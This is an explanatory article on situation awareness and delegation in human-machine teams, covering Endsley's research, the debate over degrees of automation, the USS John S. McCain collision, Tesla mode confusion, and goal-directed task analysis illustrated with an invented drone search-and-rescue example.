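# Shared goals and transparent delegation in adaptive human-machine teams

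## Situation awareness in teams that include automation

An adaptive human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a job and change how they divide it as they work. Airline pilots work this way with their autopilots, and so do drivers whose cars can steer themselves for part of a trip. Researchers study such teams in human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology concerned with how people use machines. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied military pilots early in her career and later became Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. Her central concept is situation awareness (SA), which loosely means knowing what is going on. In her work on automation, she studies how people and machines can pass work back and forth without anyone losing track of it.

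An autopilot is steering an aircraft down toward a runway. A few hundred feet above the ground, the pilot sees a truck on the runway and decides to go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. Within seconds, the pilot must either take over the flying or give the autopilot a new target. To do either safely, the pilot has to know whether the autopilot controls engine power as well as steering, what target it is set to follow, and what it will do next. If it is still in landing mode, it may push the nose down while the pilot pulls it up. If the pilot presses the go-around switch, the autopilot may fly the climb or it may disconnect and leave the climb to the pilot. Endsley gave a simpler version of this example, in which a pilot goes around while the automation is still landing, in *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a US Air Force paper on how airmen and autonomous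 systems should work together.

### Three levels of awareness and two kinds of model

Endsley's 1988 definition of SA has three levels: perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the landing, level 1 is perceiving the truck and the small label on the instrument panel that shows the autopilot's mode. Level 2 is understanding that this mode is incompatible with a climb. Level 3 is expecting the aircraft to be on the runway in twenty seconds unless somebody intervenes.

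A pilot can have the first level of situation awareness without the other two. It is easy to read a mode label correctly but harder to work out what the aircraft will do in that mode. Endsley's Air Force paper cites research in which even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their automated guidance systems.

People move from level 1 to levels 2 and 3 mostly by using knowledge they already have. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system, task or teammate works. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Processes and Effectiveness* (2022) uses an older definition by Rouse and Morris, in which mental models let people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. A situation model is a person's current picture of events, which they build with the help of mental models and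 update from moment to moment. For example, a pilot's mental model of the autopilot includes the fact that the go-around switch commands a climb, while the pilot's situation model includes the fact that the autopilot is in landing mode right now.

The difference between mental models and situation awareness matters to designers because the two fail in different ways. A pilot who has learned the wrong thing about the switch will make the same mistake on every flight until retrained, whereas one who knows every mode but thinks the autopilot is in a different one needs a better display. Endsley made a corresponding distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023). Display transparency, which means real-time information about what the automation is doing and will do, supports situation awareness, while explainability, which mostly concerns why the automation acted as it did, builds mental models.

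### Team SA and shared SA

In most of this research, a team is a group whose members share a goal, depend on one another, and each have a specific role. This definition does not require every member to be human. The National Academies committee accepts an AI system as a team member if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the others, and points out that people already make good teams with animals. Calling a machine a "teammate" does not imply that it resembles a person or that people have given up control of it.

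Team SA and shared SA are easily confused. Team SA is the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. Shared SA is the degree to which members have the same picture of what they all need to know. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, explained the difference with the crew of an F-15E, a strike aircraft with a pilot and a weapons systems operator. Both need to know where the target is relative to the aircraft. If the pilot has it right and the operator does not, the weapons are released at the wrong moment. Both also need to know when the weapons have been released, because a pilot who does not know may fail to turn away from the explosions of the crew's own bombs.

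Outside that overlap, the operator and the pilot can know quite different things. The operator doesn't need most of what the pilot knows about the engines, and the pilot can ignore most of the sensor settings. Endsley and Jones warn that sharing every detail of each person's job would only create noise, and each person would then have to search through it for the few items that matter. A display that shows all the information to everyone may therefore not improve anyone's SA.

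Team SA is more demanding than shared SA. If each member accurately understands everything their job requires, the members must agree where their jobs overlap, so complete team SA guarantees complete shared SA. Shared SA can be complete when team SA is not. For example, the pilot and operator may agree exactly about the target while the pilot has lost track of the fuel.

Two team members may also agree and both be wrong. Endsley and Jones describe four possibilities for any item that two people both need to know: they share a correct picture, they share an incorrect picture, they have different pictures and one is correct, or they have different pictures and both are incorrect. They regard the shared incorrect picture as the most dangerous because no disagreement alerts the team to the error. A crew in this state continues in its mistake until something external reveals it, such as a warning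 about terrain the crew did not expect. A test that measures only agreement would miss this error.

Team members can build a shared picture of the situation by talking, looking at the same displays, or experiencing the same environment, such as a shaking cockpit. They can also rely on a shared mental model, which is knowledge of the task and the team that is similar enough across members for each to predict the others. Two people with similar mental models will draw much the same conclusions from the same data and need fewer words to coordinate. Endsley and Jones cite a 1991 study by Mosier and Chidester in which better-performing aircrews communicated less than poorer ones, and they attribute this to shared mental models. The study counted communication, so this explanation is their interpretation. It is also slightly at odds with other work they cite, in which the captains of effective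 crews stated more of their plans and intentions aloud. Good crews probably talk less about routine matters and use some of the time saved to discuss plans. The models do not have to be identical. Endsley and Jones take seriously an objection from Duffy, who asked why anyone would use several people if they all think alike. They ask only for enough common ground that each member can understand and anticipate the actions that affect his or her own task.

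The vocabulary of situation awareness (SA) has to broaden when the second crew member is a machine. In 1997 Endsley and Jones held that SA exists only in the human mind. By 2015 Endsley was writing about autonomous systems that build their own situation models in software from sensor data and the operator's inputs, and about SA that person and machine share. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) goes further and calls for AI systems that keep models of the world, of their human teammates and of their own limits. It adds in a footnote that such "self-awareness" does not imply consciousness.

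Mismatches are also more likely between a person and a machine than within a human crew. Two people looking at the same displays interpret them differently when their goals or mental models differ. A machine often has different sensors too, and it processes their data with computer models unlike the operator's mental models. Endsley's remedy in the Air Force paper is two-way communication at all three levels of situation awareness. The person and the machine share their data, their interpretations of it, and their predictions of what will happen.

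### When "who does what" changes during the task

Delegation means giving a function to another team member, with some authority over how to do it. A pilot delegates a little by setting the autopilot to hold 3,000 feet, and much more by giving it the whole approach. The level of automation is how much of a given function (gathering information, deciding, acting) the machine performs, and it can differ between functions on the same aircraft. A handover is a transfer of control of a function between person and machine, in either direction.

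Either side can start a handover, and the field has two confusingly similar names for the two arrangements. In adaptive automation the system decides when the division of work changes. In adaptable automation the person decides. The National Academies' *Human-AI Team Interaction* (2022) takes this distinction from Oppermann and from Miller and colleagues. (An "adaptive team" may use either arrangement or both.)

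The committee's example of adaptive automation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US fighter aircraft. According to Endsley's Air Force paper, the F-16's system continuously monitors for an impending ground impact and computes possible escape paths. At the last possible instant it takes control, flies the recovery, and returns the aircraft to the pilot with its wings level. Control is therefore handed over twice in quick succession without the pilot ordering it. The committee notes that people credit the system with saving several lives, but that it may also make pilots complacent.

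A pilot who switches on an autopilot knows, at least for the moment, that it is on. When adaptive automation makes the change, the pilot has to learn of it some other way. Researchers expect adaptable automation to help partly because the person who chooses the change can prepare for it.

The National Academies committee argues that people can learn a fixed division of work once, as part of a stable mental model, like knowing which pedal is the brake. But when responsibility for a task can shift between person and machine according to current needs and capabilities, that knowledge goes out of date. The current assignments then belong to the situation model, along with the current goals and plans, the progress of each task, and the state and mode of each person and machine doing the work. The committee says this information needs "active maintenance" as part of SA.

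The assignment of work becomes one more thing for the pilot to perceive, understand and project, alongside altitude and weather. The pilot must perceive that the autopilot now controls engine power, understand which tasks remain with the pilot, and anticipate when the autopilot will return that control. This takes attention that the pilot also needs for other things. A person who last checked the assignments five minutes ago may have an outdated picture without realizing it. Automation also tends to weaken the awareness that this tracking requires. Operators who have let a machine do the work are slower to notice its failures and take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

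Mental models remain important. Pilots of an aircraft with automatic collision avoidance still need to know in advance what triggers the system and how it recovers the aircraft, since they will have no time to find out when it activates. However, they can no longer learn in advance whether they or the system will have control at a given moment.

The committee reached this conclusion by reasoning from what situation awareness is, and it cites no experiment that isolates the burden of tracking a changing division of work. The reasoning looks sound, but it doesn't establish how much a person has to track or how best to provide that information. The National Academies say more research is needed on the awareness needs that arise when assignments shift.

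### How the work developed

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness (SA) described the awareness of an individual. Two papers in 1995 developed it into a theory of how attention, working memory, expectations, goals and mental models shape what a person perceives and understands, and one of them added a definition of team SA. Endsley and Jones's 1997 report covered shared SA and the displays, habits and common knowledge that produce it. All of this work concerned human crews, and automation appeared mainly as something that could lower a crew member's SA.

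*Autonomous Horizons*, which Endsley signed as Chief Scientist in June 2015, treats the machine as a member of the team. Its main idea is "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task, a subsystem or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances change. Endsley argued that every such exchange must be based on shared SA.

Endsley next chaired the eleven-member committee that wrote *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report for the Air Force Research Laboratory that includes the chapters on teamwork, SA and interaction. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), she distinguished three things a human-AI team must be aware of: the work, the agents doing it, and how they are working together. Researchers now apply team SA to AI agents that plan their own work. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) finds that team SA is still useful for specifying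 what people and AI must perceive, comprehend and project, but that changes in trust, learning and authority over time put it under strain.

The sequence is consistent partly because Endsley wrote, co-wrote or chaired everything in that account from 1988 to 2023, and the 2022 chapter on SA relies heavily on her earlier papers. The other ten committee members did endorse the result, which gives it some additional support. The same chapter reports that Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found 47 studies in which SA predicted performance, but that count doesn't show how often SA fails to predict it.

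### Two conditions for passing work back and forth

This research implies that a team whose division of work changes during the task needs shared goals and transparent delegation. Goals are shared when people and machine are working toward the same ends at the same time, even after those ends change. Delegation is transparent when the people can readily see what the machine now controls, what it is trying to achieve, how much latitude it has, and when control will change.

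The pairing of shared goals with transparent delegation condenses several of Endsley's texts, and *Autonomous Horizons* comes closest to stating it. There she wrote that flexible autonomy needs shared SA to support goals, the allocation of functions, the communication of decisions and the alignment of tasks. One of her design guidelines in the same paper requires the automation's current goals, assumptions and projected actions to be visible to the airman.

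Either shared goals or transparent delegation can fail while the other holds. In the go-around, the pilot may know that the autopilot is flying and is set to land. The delegation is then transparent but the goals differ, and because the pilot can see this, pressing a switch may fix it. Now suppose that the pilot and autopilot are both landing, but the pilot wrongly believes that the automation is also holding the airspeed. They have the same goal, but the aircraft is slowing down and neither is controlling its speed.

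Goals also affect awareness. Level 2 SA is an understanding of what the data mean for some purpose, so two team members with different purposes can correctly draw different conclusions from the same reading. A tailwind helps a pilot who wants to save fuel on the way home but is a problem for one about to land on a short runway. Sharing data will not give team members the same understanding if their goals differ.

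Team members who share the same overall goal still have different subgoals that come with their roles. The National Academies committee asks only that these subgoals not conflict and that everyone understand the overall goal. The committee also concedes that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". It is unclear because subgoals that serve the same mission can conflict, even in a well-drilled human crew. In a strike aircraft, for example, holding steady to release a weapon and turning away from ground fire both serve the mission, but for a few seconds the crew cannot do both.

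## How hidden delegation erodes the operator's awareness

Delegation is opaque, rather than transparent, when a crew misunderstands what it has handed over. The crew is then unaware of the problem, whereas a strike crew whose subgoals conflict for a few seconds at least knows about the conflict. For example, a pilot who wrongly believes that the automation is holding the airspeed does not discover the mistake until the aircraft gets slow enough for something else to reveal it.

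An operator's awareness starts to erode before anything fails. According to Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, people who are out of the loop are slow to detect that something is wrong, and then slow to work out what the automation was doing so that they can take over by hand. The National Academies committee attributes this out-of-the-loop problem to poor monitoring and misplaced trust, poor feedback from the automation, and people's lower engagement in the work.

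### How operators fall out of the loop

Suppose an operator checks every minute that an autopilot is holding its altitude, and for a month it always is. The checks take attention and turn up nothing, so the operator makes fewer of them. Level 1 situation awareness (perception) suffers first, because the operator is looking elsewhere when the altitude starts to drift and so has nothing to interpret or project. An observer would see the operator glance at the panel less often, and then respond late when an alarm sounds.

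Some of this inattention is deliberate. The committee points out that people often install automation so that operators can do something else, which makes it likely that they will. An employer who gives the operator a second job cannot reasonably expect the first to get the same scrutiny as before. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of driving research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over. A car at 110 km/h covers more than 800 metres in that time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on how much drivers' attention wanders, with some studies showing a marked rise in glances away from the road when the automation is on.

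Trust can also be too low. An operator who has seen many false alarms may ignore a real one or switch off protective functions.

Even an attentive operator may have no cue to notice. A pilot flying by hand feels through the controls that ice is building up on the wings. An autopilot can make the same corrections without the pilot feeling anything until it reaches its limit and disconnects. Here too level 1 SA suffers first, but looking harder would not help, because the cue is missing or reduced to a few letters on a crowded screen. Projection suffers soon after, since nobody can predict what a system will do without knowing its mode. The operator can be looking at the right panel and still be surprised. Endsley lists "What's it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" as typical questions from operators in this state.

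The third cause, passive processing, is harder to spot because the operator may be watching a good display. An operator who only approves a route can skip relating the wind, fuel and traffic to the purpose of the trip, which choosing a route would require. Level 2 SA suffers first because the operator sees the data without working out what they mean. An observer might notice approvals that come too quickly for a real check, or an operator who can read out every value but hesitates when asked what follows from them.

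For monitoring and feedback, the level that suffers first follows from the definitions of SA. For passive processing there is an experiment.

### The navigation experiment

In a 1995 study by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions for a car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The five conditions ranged from manual, in which participants decided everything themselves, to full automation, in which the system did. In the other three, the system gave advice, proposed a choice for the person to accept, or acted unless the person vetoed it. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

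People with lower situation awareness (SA) took longer to decide after the automation failed. Participants had the poorest awareness and recovered most slowly under full automation, and did better on both under intermediate levels. Those who had worked with the automation could still report the data but understood less of what the data meant for the trip, which is a loss of level 2 SA (comprehension). Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Inattention and missing feedback don't explain the result well, because participants had taken in the data.

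The participants' understanding fell even though they had no competing task to distract them. That makes the result more worrying for real workplaces, where there are usually distractions. However, the measured effect was a slower decision, which matters little to someone planning a route the night before but a great deal to a pilot a few hundred feet above a runway. The experiment also doesn't show how large the delay would be for an expert.

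### The lumberjack effect and its critics

Individual experiments on this question disagree. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. By "degree" they meant both how many stages of a task the machine handles, from gathering information to acting, and how much of each stage it does. They were testing whether more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails. Wickens called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

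Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness (SA). All three were in the predicted direction, but the SA result only just reached statistical significance. Of the eleven experiments that measured SA, five found a loss with more automation, four found no difference and two found a gain. Rankings discard the size of differences, so these averages don't show how many seconds an operator loses.

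The most quoted finding is that the harm begins when automation selects the action as well as analysing the information. Across six experiments that compared the two, the correlation between this added automation and performance after failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured performance after failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had run both. The finding is a good reason to be careful about handing over decisions, but rather weak evidence for a general law.

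Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, objected to the choice of participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they counted only four experiments out of 18 that used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured SA, and none found an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the meta-analysis might predict what students do after a few hours' training, but that it offered little evidence about professionals in complex workplaces.

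Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then analysed an experiment in which licensed crews ran a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, using procedures automated to different degrees. Awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Two other nuclear simulator studies had similar results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe one in which experts searched the records of a highly automated plant start-up for out-of-the-loop events and found 17 probable cases, but closer analysis did not show the expected drop in performance. In the other, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without reducing awareness or performance after a failure, although most of the participants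 were engineers working alone.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2020 experiment had not tested their claim ("DOA" is degree of automation). A valve in the plant had failed, while the automated procedure system kept working. A more capable assistant that works properly ought to help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had not measured routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With only eight crews, it might also have missed a real difference.

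Wickens and colleagues objected to the awareness measure, which compared crews' ratings of how important various plant readings were with experts' judgments. They pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, so the questionnaire may have tested mental models more than situation models. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to operators' own reports of more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased.

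Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint about numbers by adding data from two more test scenarios, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. Endsley sides with Wickens on most points, but she accepts the valve fault as typical of many real automation failures. In a later nuclear study, Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and a lower workload, but reduced operators' situation awareness.

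The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for novices doing laboratory tasks but unsettled for expert crews. Its defenders also cite aviation accidents, which show that experienced pilots can lose track of automation. But accident files mostly leave out crews who recovered, so they cannot show how often the problem occurs or whether more automation makes it more common.

### The automation conundrum

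Endsley's automation conundrum is that adding automation to a system, and making that automation more reliable, leaves the people who supervise it less aware of what matters and less able to step in. Fixing most of the faults therefore makes the remaining ones harder for the operator to catch.

The argument has four premises:

1. People watch automation less as it becomes more reliable and takes over more of the work.
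2. People who watch less and decide less have poorer SA.
3. People with poorer SA take over more slowly or less well.
4. Situations will remain that the automation cannot handle and in which somebody expects the person to take over.

The first three are empirical claims about people's tendencies, so one attentive crew does not refute them. Research on complacency supports the first, particularly when operators have other tasks. Wickens and Jamieson disagree about the second. Endsley and Kiris found the link described in the third in their own experiment, and later studies have found that people with better SA take over faster when automation fails.

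Unlike the others, the fourth premise depends on the machine and on the job its owners give to people. Very reliable automation can therefore avoid the conundrum, but only if nobody has to step in when it fails. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system comes close to meeting this condition. It acts when the pilot has already failed to, so recovering the aircraft doesn't depend on the pilot being alert.

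Short of that point, greater reliability can still make the whole system safer. Suppose that automation fails once in 1,000 hours and the operator misses one failure in ten. That gives one unrecovered failure every 10,000 hours. Now suppose that engineers make the automation a hundred times more reliable and the operator, having grown complacent, misses half the failures. Unrecovered failures now happen once every 200,000 hours, so the system is twenty times safer even though the operator misses five times the share of failures. These figures are invented, but any real case has the same structure. The conundrum is a reason not to count on the operator to be as good a backup as before, but it doesn't imply that less reliable automation would be safer.

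Endsley's 2018 lecture applied this to cars. She argued that drivers of automated cars must stay alert and able to intervene until the cars outperform human drivers on their own. She compared Waymo's test cars, which drove about 5,600 miles per disengagement of the automation in 2017, with human drivers, who averaged about 490,000 miles per crash in 2015. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since most disengagements would not have led to a crash. Waymo has since put cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so loss of driver awareness is not a problem in those cars. The conundrum still applies to cars that steer themselves but need a person ready to take over.

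The National Academies committee doubts there is an easy fix for that middle ground. Leaving part of the task to the operator improves situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough. Better displays help only if the operator looks at them.

### Not knowing who has control

Most of this research concerns operators who do not know the machine's mode, target or next action. An operator can also be wrong about who is in control. Asking the operator "What will it do next?" tests knowledge of the machine's behaviour, while asking "If you turned the wheel now, what would happen?" tests knowledge of who has control.

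A mistake about who has control is particularly hard for the person making it to recognise. If an operator believes they are steering and the ship does not respond, they will naturally conclude that the steering has broken. They will then start the emergency procedure for that failure, which may be the wrong thing to do.

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait when the destroyer's crew thought they had lost steering. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no malfunction in the steering.

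Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the events for the news organisation ProPublica from the NTSB and Navy investigations. Sailors controlled the McCain's steering and speed from touch-screen consoles and could move each function from one station to another. The captain had come to distrust the system, which raised 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering and quickly fixed. At about 4:35 a.m., after another false alarm, he ordered the steering into backup manual mode, which gave him more direct control with fewer automated functions.

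Backup manual mode also removed a safeguard. Normally, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved between them. In this mode, another station could take the steering without anyone's agreement. The design was sensible because sailors elsewhere would have to take control at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. But the captain did not clearly understand the risk, and the manual on board was three years out of date.

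About 45 minutes later, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor, at the neighbouring station called the lee helm, to take over the speed. The crew had rarely practised this. The ship's two propellers had separate speed controls, which a sailor could link so that they moved together, but the crew had to transfer each control separately.

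| Function | What the crew intended | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Stay at the helm | Moved to the lee helm | The steering had failed |
| Left propeller | Move to the lee helm | Moved to the lee helm | It had moved |
| Right propeller | Move to the lee helm | Stayed at the helm, then moved late | The lee helmsman noticed the delay |
| Link between the propellers | Keep them moving together | Separated during the transfer | The lee helmsman thought he had rejoined them |

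The helmsman nudged the wheel left and then right, got no response, and called out a loss of steering at 5:20:39. His screen and the lee helmsman's both named the station that had control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary word-processor type. Neither man noticed what it showed, so it did not improve their situation awareness.

An officer then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman moved the speed control, but the link was broken, so only the left propeller slowed. The right one kept driving the ship at about 20 knots, and the McCain swung left by more than 45 degrees in 79 seconds. The captain saw an indicator showing the rudders pointing straight ahead and could not understand why the ship was turning.

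The response to the supposed failure made the turn worse. Sailors at the steering station in the stern took control, believing the bridge had lost it. According to the Naval Safety Command, they did not know that their station already had the rudder set 33 degrees to the left, so the rudder swung hard to the left. Control shifted between stations several more times, and the ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

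Nobody has established exactly which touch transferred the steering from one station to another. The sailors nearby all denied doing it, and investigators relied on the system's logs. Singapore's investigators also concluded that there was confusion about which station had the steering, according to Professional Mariner's *Report cites 'sudden turn' by USS John S. McCain before fatal collision*.

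There is less agreement about how much the design was to blame. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* names the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, since it led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The board listed the crew's loss of SA and the use of backup manual mode among the contributing factors. Miller and colleagues also quote its finding that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely. The US Navy emphasised complacency and overconfidence, but conceded that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to use the console during a loss of steering. These explanations are compatible, because training might have taught the crew to check the small green label, and a better label would have reduced the training they needed.

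The McCain collision is strong evidence that a team needs to see who has control. It offers little evidence about the automation conundrum, because the helmsman was actively steering, the captain distrusted the system, and control passed between two people through software. If anything, the captain's choice of a more manual mode made the transfer easier to miss. Everyone on the bridge also shared the goal of passing the tanker safely.

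Afterwards the Navy sent its destroyers new instructions on avoiding accidental transfers of control and said it had improved training throughout the fleet. It also planned to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to new destroyers and to 32 existing ones over seven years. A physical throttle lets a sailor see and feel where each propeller's control is set, which was not obvious from the on-screen sliders that night.

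### Mode confusion in a Tesla

Drivers face similar problems with far less training. In a 2017 study, Endsley recorded six months of her own driving in a Tesla Model S, noting her situation awareness and any trouble with the automation. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and gaps in her training and her mental model of the car. She also reported being more easily distracted.

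The car's design can confuse drivers because its steering assistance and its adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, are separate functions. When a driver turns the wheel firmly, the steering assistance switches off but the cruise control stays on. A driver who thinks of both as "the autopilot" may then believe they have full control when they control only the steering. A driver can also believe they have switched on both functions when only the cruise control is on. The car then holds its speed and its distance from the car ahead while nobody steers.

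In the first case the driver is wrong about who controls the speed. A driver can also know which functions are on and still be surprised by what they do, for example when the cruise control accelerates because the car ahead has left the lane. More practice with the car may prevent that surprise, but it isn't a reliable way to know which functions are on today.

Endsley also found that automation made her SA more variable. A driver who doesn't have to steer can look further ahead, and for a while may know more about the traffic than someone driving by hand, but can also use the spare attention to look at a phone. This may partly explain why experiments on automation and SA disagree, because average SA depends on what people do with the attention they have saved.

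This evidence is limited because it comes from a single driver. As an expert in SA, she was probably better than most at recognising her own confusion, and there was no comparison with ordinary driving. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study, provides some outside support. Its video of people driving a Model S on open roads showed behaviour that suggested complacency and too much trust in the automation.

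### Warning signs

An observer can look for the following signs during a simulation or at work. They come from the cases and experiments above, and nobody has validated them as a set.

- The operator moves a control, gets no response and reports a fault before checking who has control.
- Two members of the team give different answers when asked who is handling a function.
- Control moves without either side acknowledging it.
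- The operator asks what the automation is doing, or is surprised by it while looking at the correct display.
- The operator can read out the current values but cannot explain what they mean for the next few minutes.
- Checks become less frequent the longer the automation goes without a failure.
- The crew routinely dismisses alerts or switches to a backup mode, and nobody can say which protections that removes.

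## Working out what each team member needs to know

Most of those warning signs appear only once a team is at work, so to prevent the problems behind them, a designer has to decide beforehand what each member needs to know. The McCain's consoles showed which station had steering control only in a small green label. That might be enough for a fact the helmsman seldom needs, but he had to know which station had control in order to steer.

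Endsley's goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) identifies what a person needs to know by starting with their goals, then working out the decisions those goals require and the information each decision requires. Endsley's *Determining SA Requirements* puts this analysis before any design work, because designers cannot support situation awareness (SA) until they know what it consists of in the job at hand.

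### From goals to information

GDTA identifies the information people need to reach their goals. It deliberately leaves out what they do and in what order, which an ordinary task analysis records. A pilot with a paper chart and a pilot with a flight computer perform different tasks, but both need to know how far they are off course. Because the goal stays the same when the equipment changes, the analysis remains useful when a machine takes over part of the work. It can also reveal information that people need but no existing instrument supplies.

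The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. Read the manuals, job descriptions and performance standards, so that the experts' vocabulary makes sense. Don't settle on the goals yet, or the interviews will only confirm them.
2. Interview people who do the job, one at a time if possible, since a talkative expert can drown out the others. Start with what they are trying to achieve overall.
3. Arrange the answers as a tree, with one overall goal, usually three to six main goals, and subgoals beneath them. "Fill in the weather log" is a task and stays out.
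4. Under each subgoal, write the decisions it requires as questions. "Do I have the forecast?" is too narrow, because a yes or no settles it. "How will the weather affect the search?" is about right.
5. Under each decision, list the information it needs at the three levels of SA: perception, comprehension and projection. Experts often name raw data such as altitude, so ask what they use it for. If they name something broad, ask what goes into it.
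6. Take one branch of the draft to the next expert, correct it and repeat. The whole tree at once tends to overwhelm people.
7. Ask a larger group of experts to check the result, then watch people at work. If somebody looks for information that has no place in the tree, find out why.

Analysing one job can take three to ten sessions. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written mainly at the US research organisation MITRE, recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role and planning on 90 minutes per interview. The analysis must cover every role in a team. *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams* (Riley, Bolstad and colleagues, 2002) took this role-by-role approach with army staff, starting from the individual members' goals.

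The published accounts give less detail on how to turn interview notes into a tree. Dulude (2024), in *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, asked other practitioners about this in an online forum. Endsley replied that her team usually drafts a tree from the first interview and background knowledge, then uses its gaps to guide the later interviews. Another practitioner tagged documents with software and had engineers from several disciplines review the tags to reduce bias. Two careful analysts could still draw different trees. When experts approve a tree, they confirm that they recognise their job in it, which is weaker evidence than an improvement in their work.

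### A coordinator and six search drones

Suppose a walker has gone missing in partly wooded hills. A rescue coordinator has a ground team, and a helicopter is on the way. Software directs six drones with heat-sensing cameras. It divides the area into sectors, plans each drone's route and reports anything that might be a person. The coordinator sets the search priorities, decides which reports the ground team should check, and can take direct control of any drone. This example is invented, and a real analysis would need the interviews.

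Part of the goal tree might look like this:

- Overall goal: bring the walker to safety without harming the searchers
  - 1. Find the walker
    - 1.1 Search the most promising areas first
      - Decision: Where should the drones search next?
    - 1.2 Identify possible sightings
      - Decision: Which sighting should the ground team check first?
  - 2. Reach the walker and give first aid
    - 2.1 Choose a safe way in
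      - Decision: Which route should the ground team take?
  - 3. Keep the searchers and aircraft safe
    - 3.1 Keep the drones clear of the helicopter
      - Decision: Which airspace must the drones leave, and when?

To decide where the drones should search next, the coordinator needs to perceive the walker's last known position, the weather and the drones' coverage so far. Comprehension means judging how likely the walker is to be in each sector, including those a drone has already flown over, since a heat camera detects little through dense trees. Projection means estimating how far the walker could get before dark and which sectors the fog will reach first.

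The tree has to include goals that nobody is currently pursuing. A pilot busy evading a missile can fly into the ground because he or she has stopped thinking about terrain clearance. A coordinator absorbed in a promising sighting could forget the helicopter in the same way, and would need a reminder that doesn't depend on the current goal.

### Adding the machine to the analysis

So far the analysis has mostly produced facts about the walker and the hills. Once a machine does part of the work, people also need to know about the machine. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* divides what people need to know into three kinds of situation awareness (SA). Taskwork SA covers the task and its environment, such as the walker's last known position. Agent SA covers the automation's state and limits, for example that its cameras miss people under trees. Teamwork SA covers who is doing what and how one member's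 work affects another's.

Experts who have never used the planned system will struggle to say what they would need to know about it, so McDermott and colleagues have the interviewer describe the intended automation at the start. Later questions cover topics such as anomalies, improvisation and what an experienced person notices that others miss. Because the questions focus on working with a machine and do not cover every decision in the job, they supplement a GDTA but cannot replace it.

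Engineers can work out what the machine needs to know from the functions they give it. A program that plans routes over hills needs terrain heights and wind speeds. It "knows" them only in the sense that it holds them in a form it can act on. *Autonomous Horizons*, the US Air Force paper, lists the same eleven kinds of information for airman and machine, including the validity of the data, current goals, task assignments, each side's ability to do its tasks, and projected actions.

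For the search, the needs of the two members might come out as follows.

| Kind of SA | Level | The coordinator needs to know | The drone system needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | Perception | The walker's last known position and the time of it; the ground team's position | The walker's last known position and the time of it; terrain and wind along each route |
| Taskwork | Comprehension | The search priorities; how thoroughly the drones have searched each sector; how urgently the walker needs treatment | The search priorities; how thoroughly the drones have searched each sector; how fast the walker can move |
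| Taskwork | Projection | Which airspace the helicopter will need, and when; when the ground team can reach each sighting | Which airspace the helicopter will need, and when; when the wind will exceed the drones' limits |
| Agent | Perception | Whether the system is running and receiving data | Battery, camera and radio readings from each drone; whether the coordinator has opened the latest alert |
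| Agent | Comprehension | What the cameras tend to miss | Whether the coordinator is free to answer a question |
| Agent | Projection | When each drone must leave to recharge | When each drone must leave to recharge; how soon the coordinator is likely to reply |
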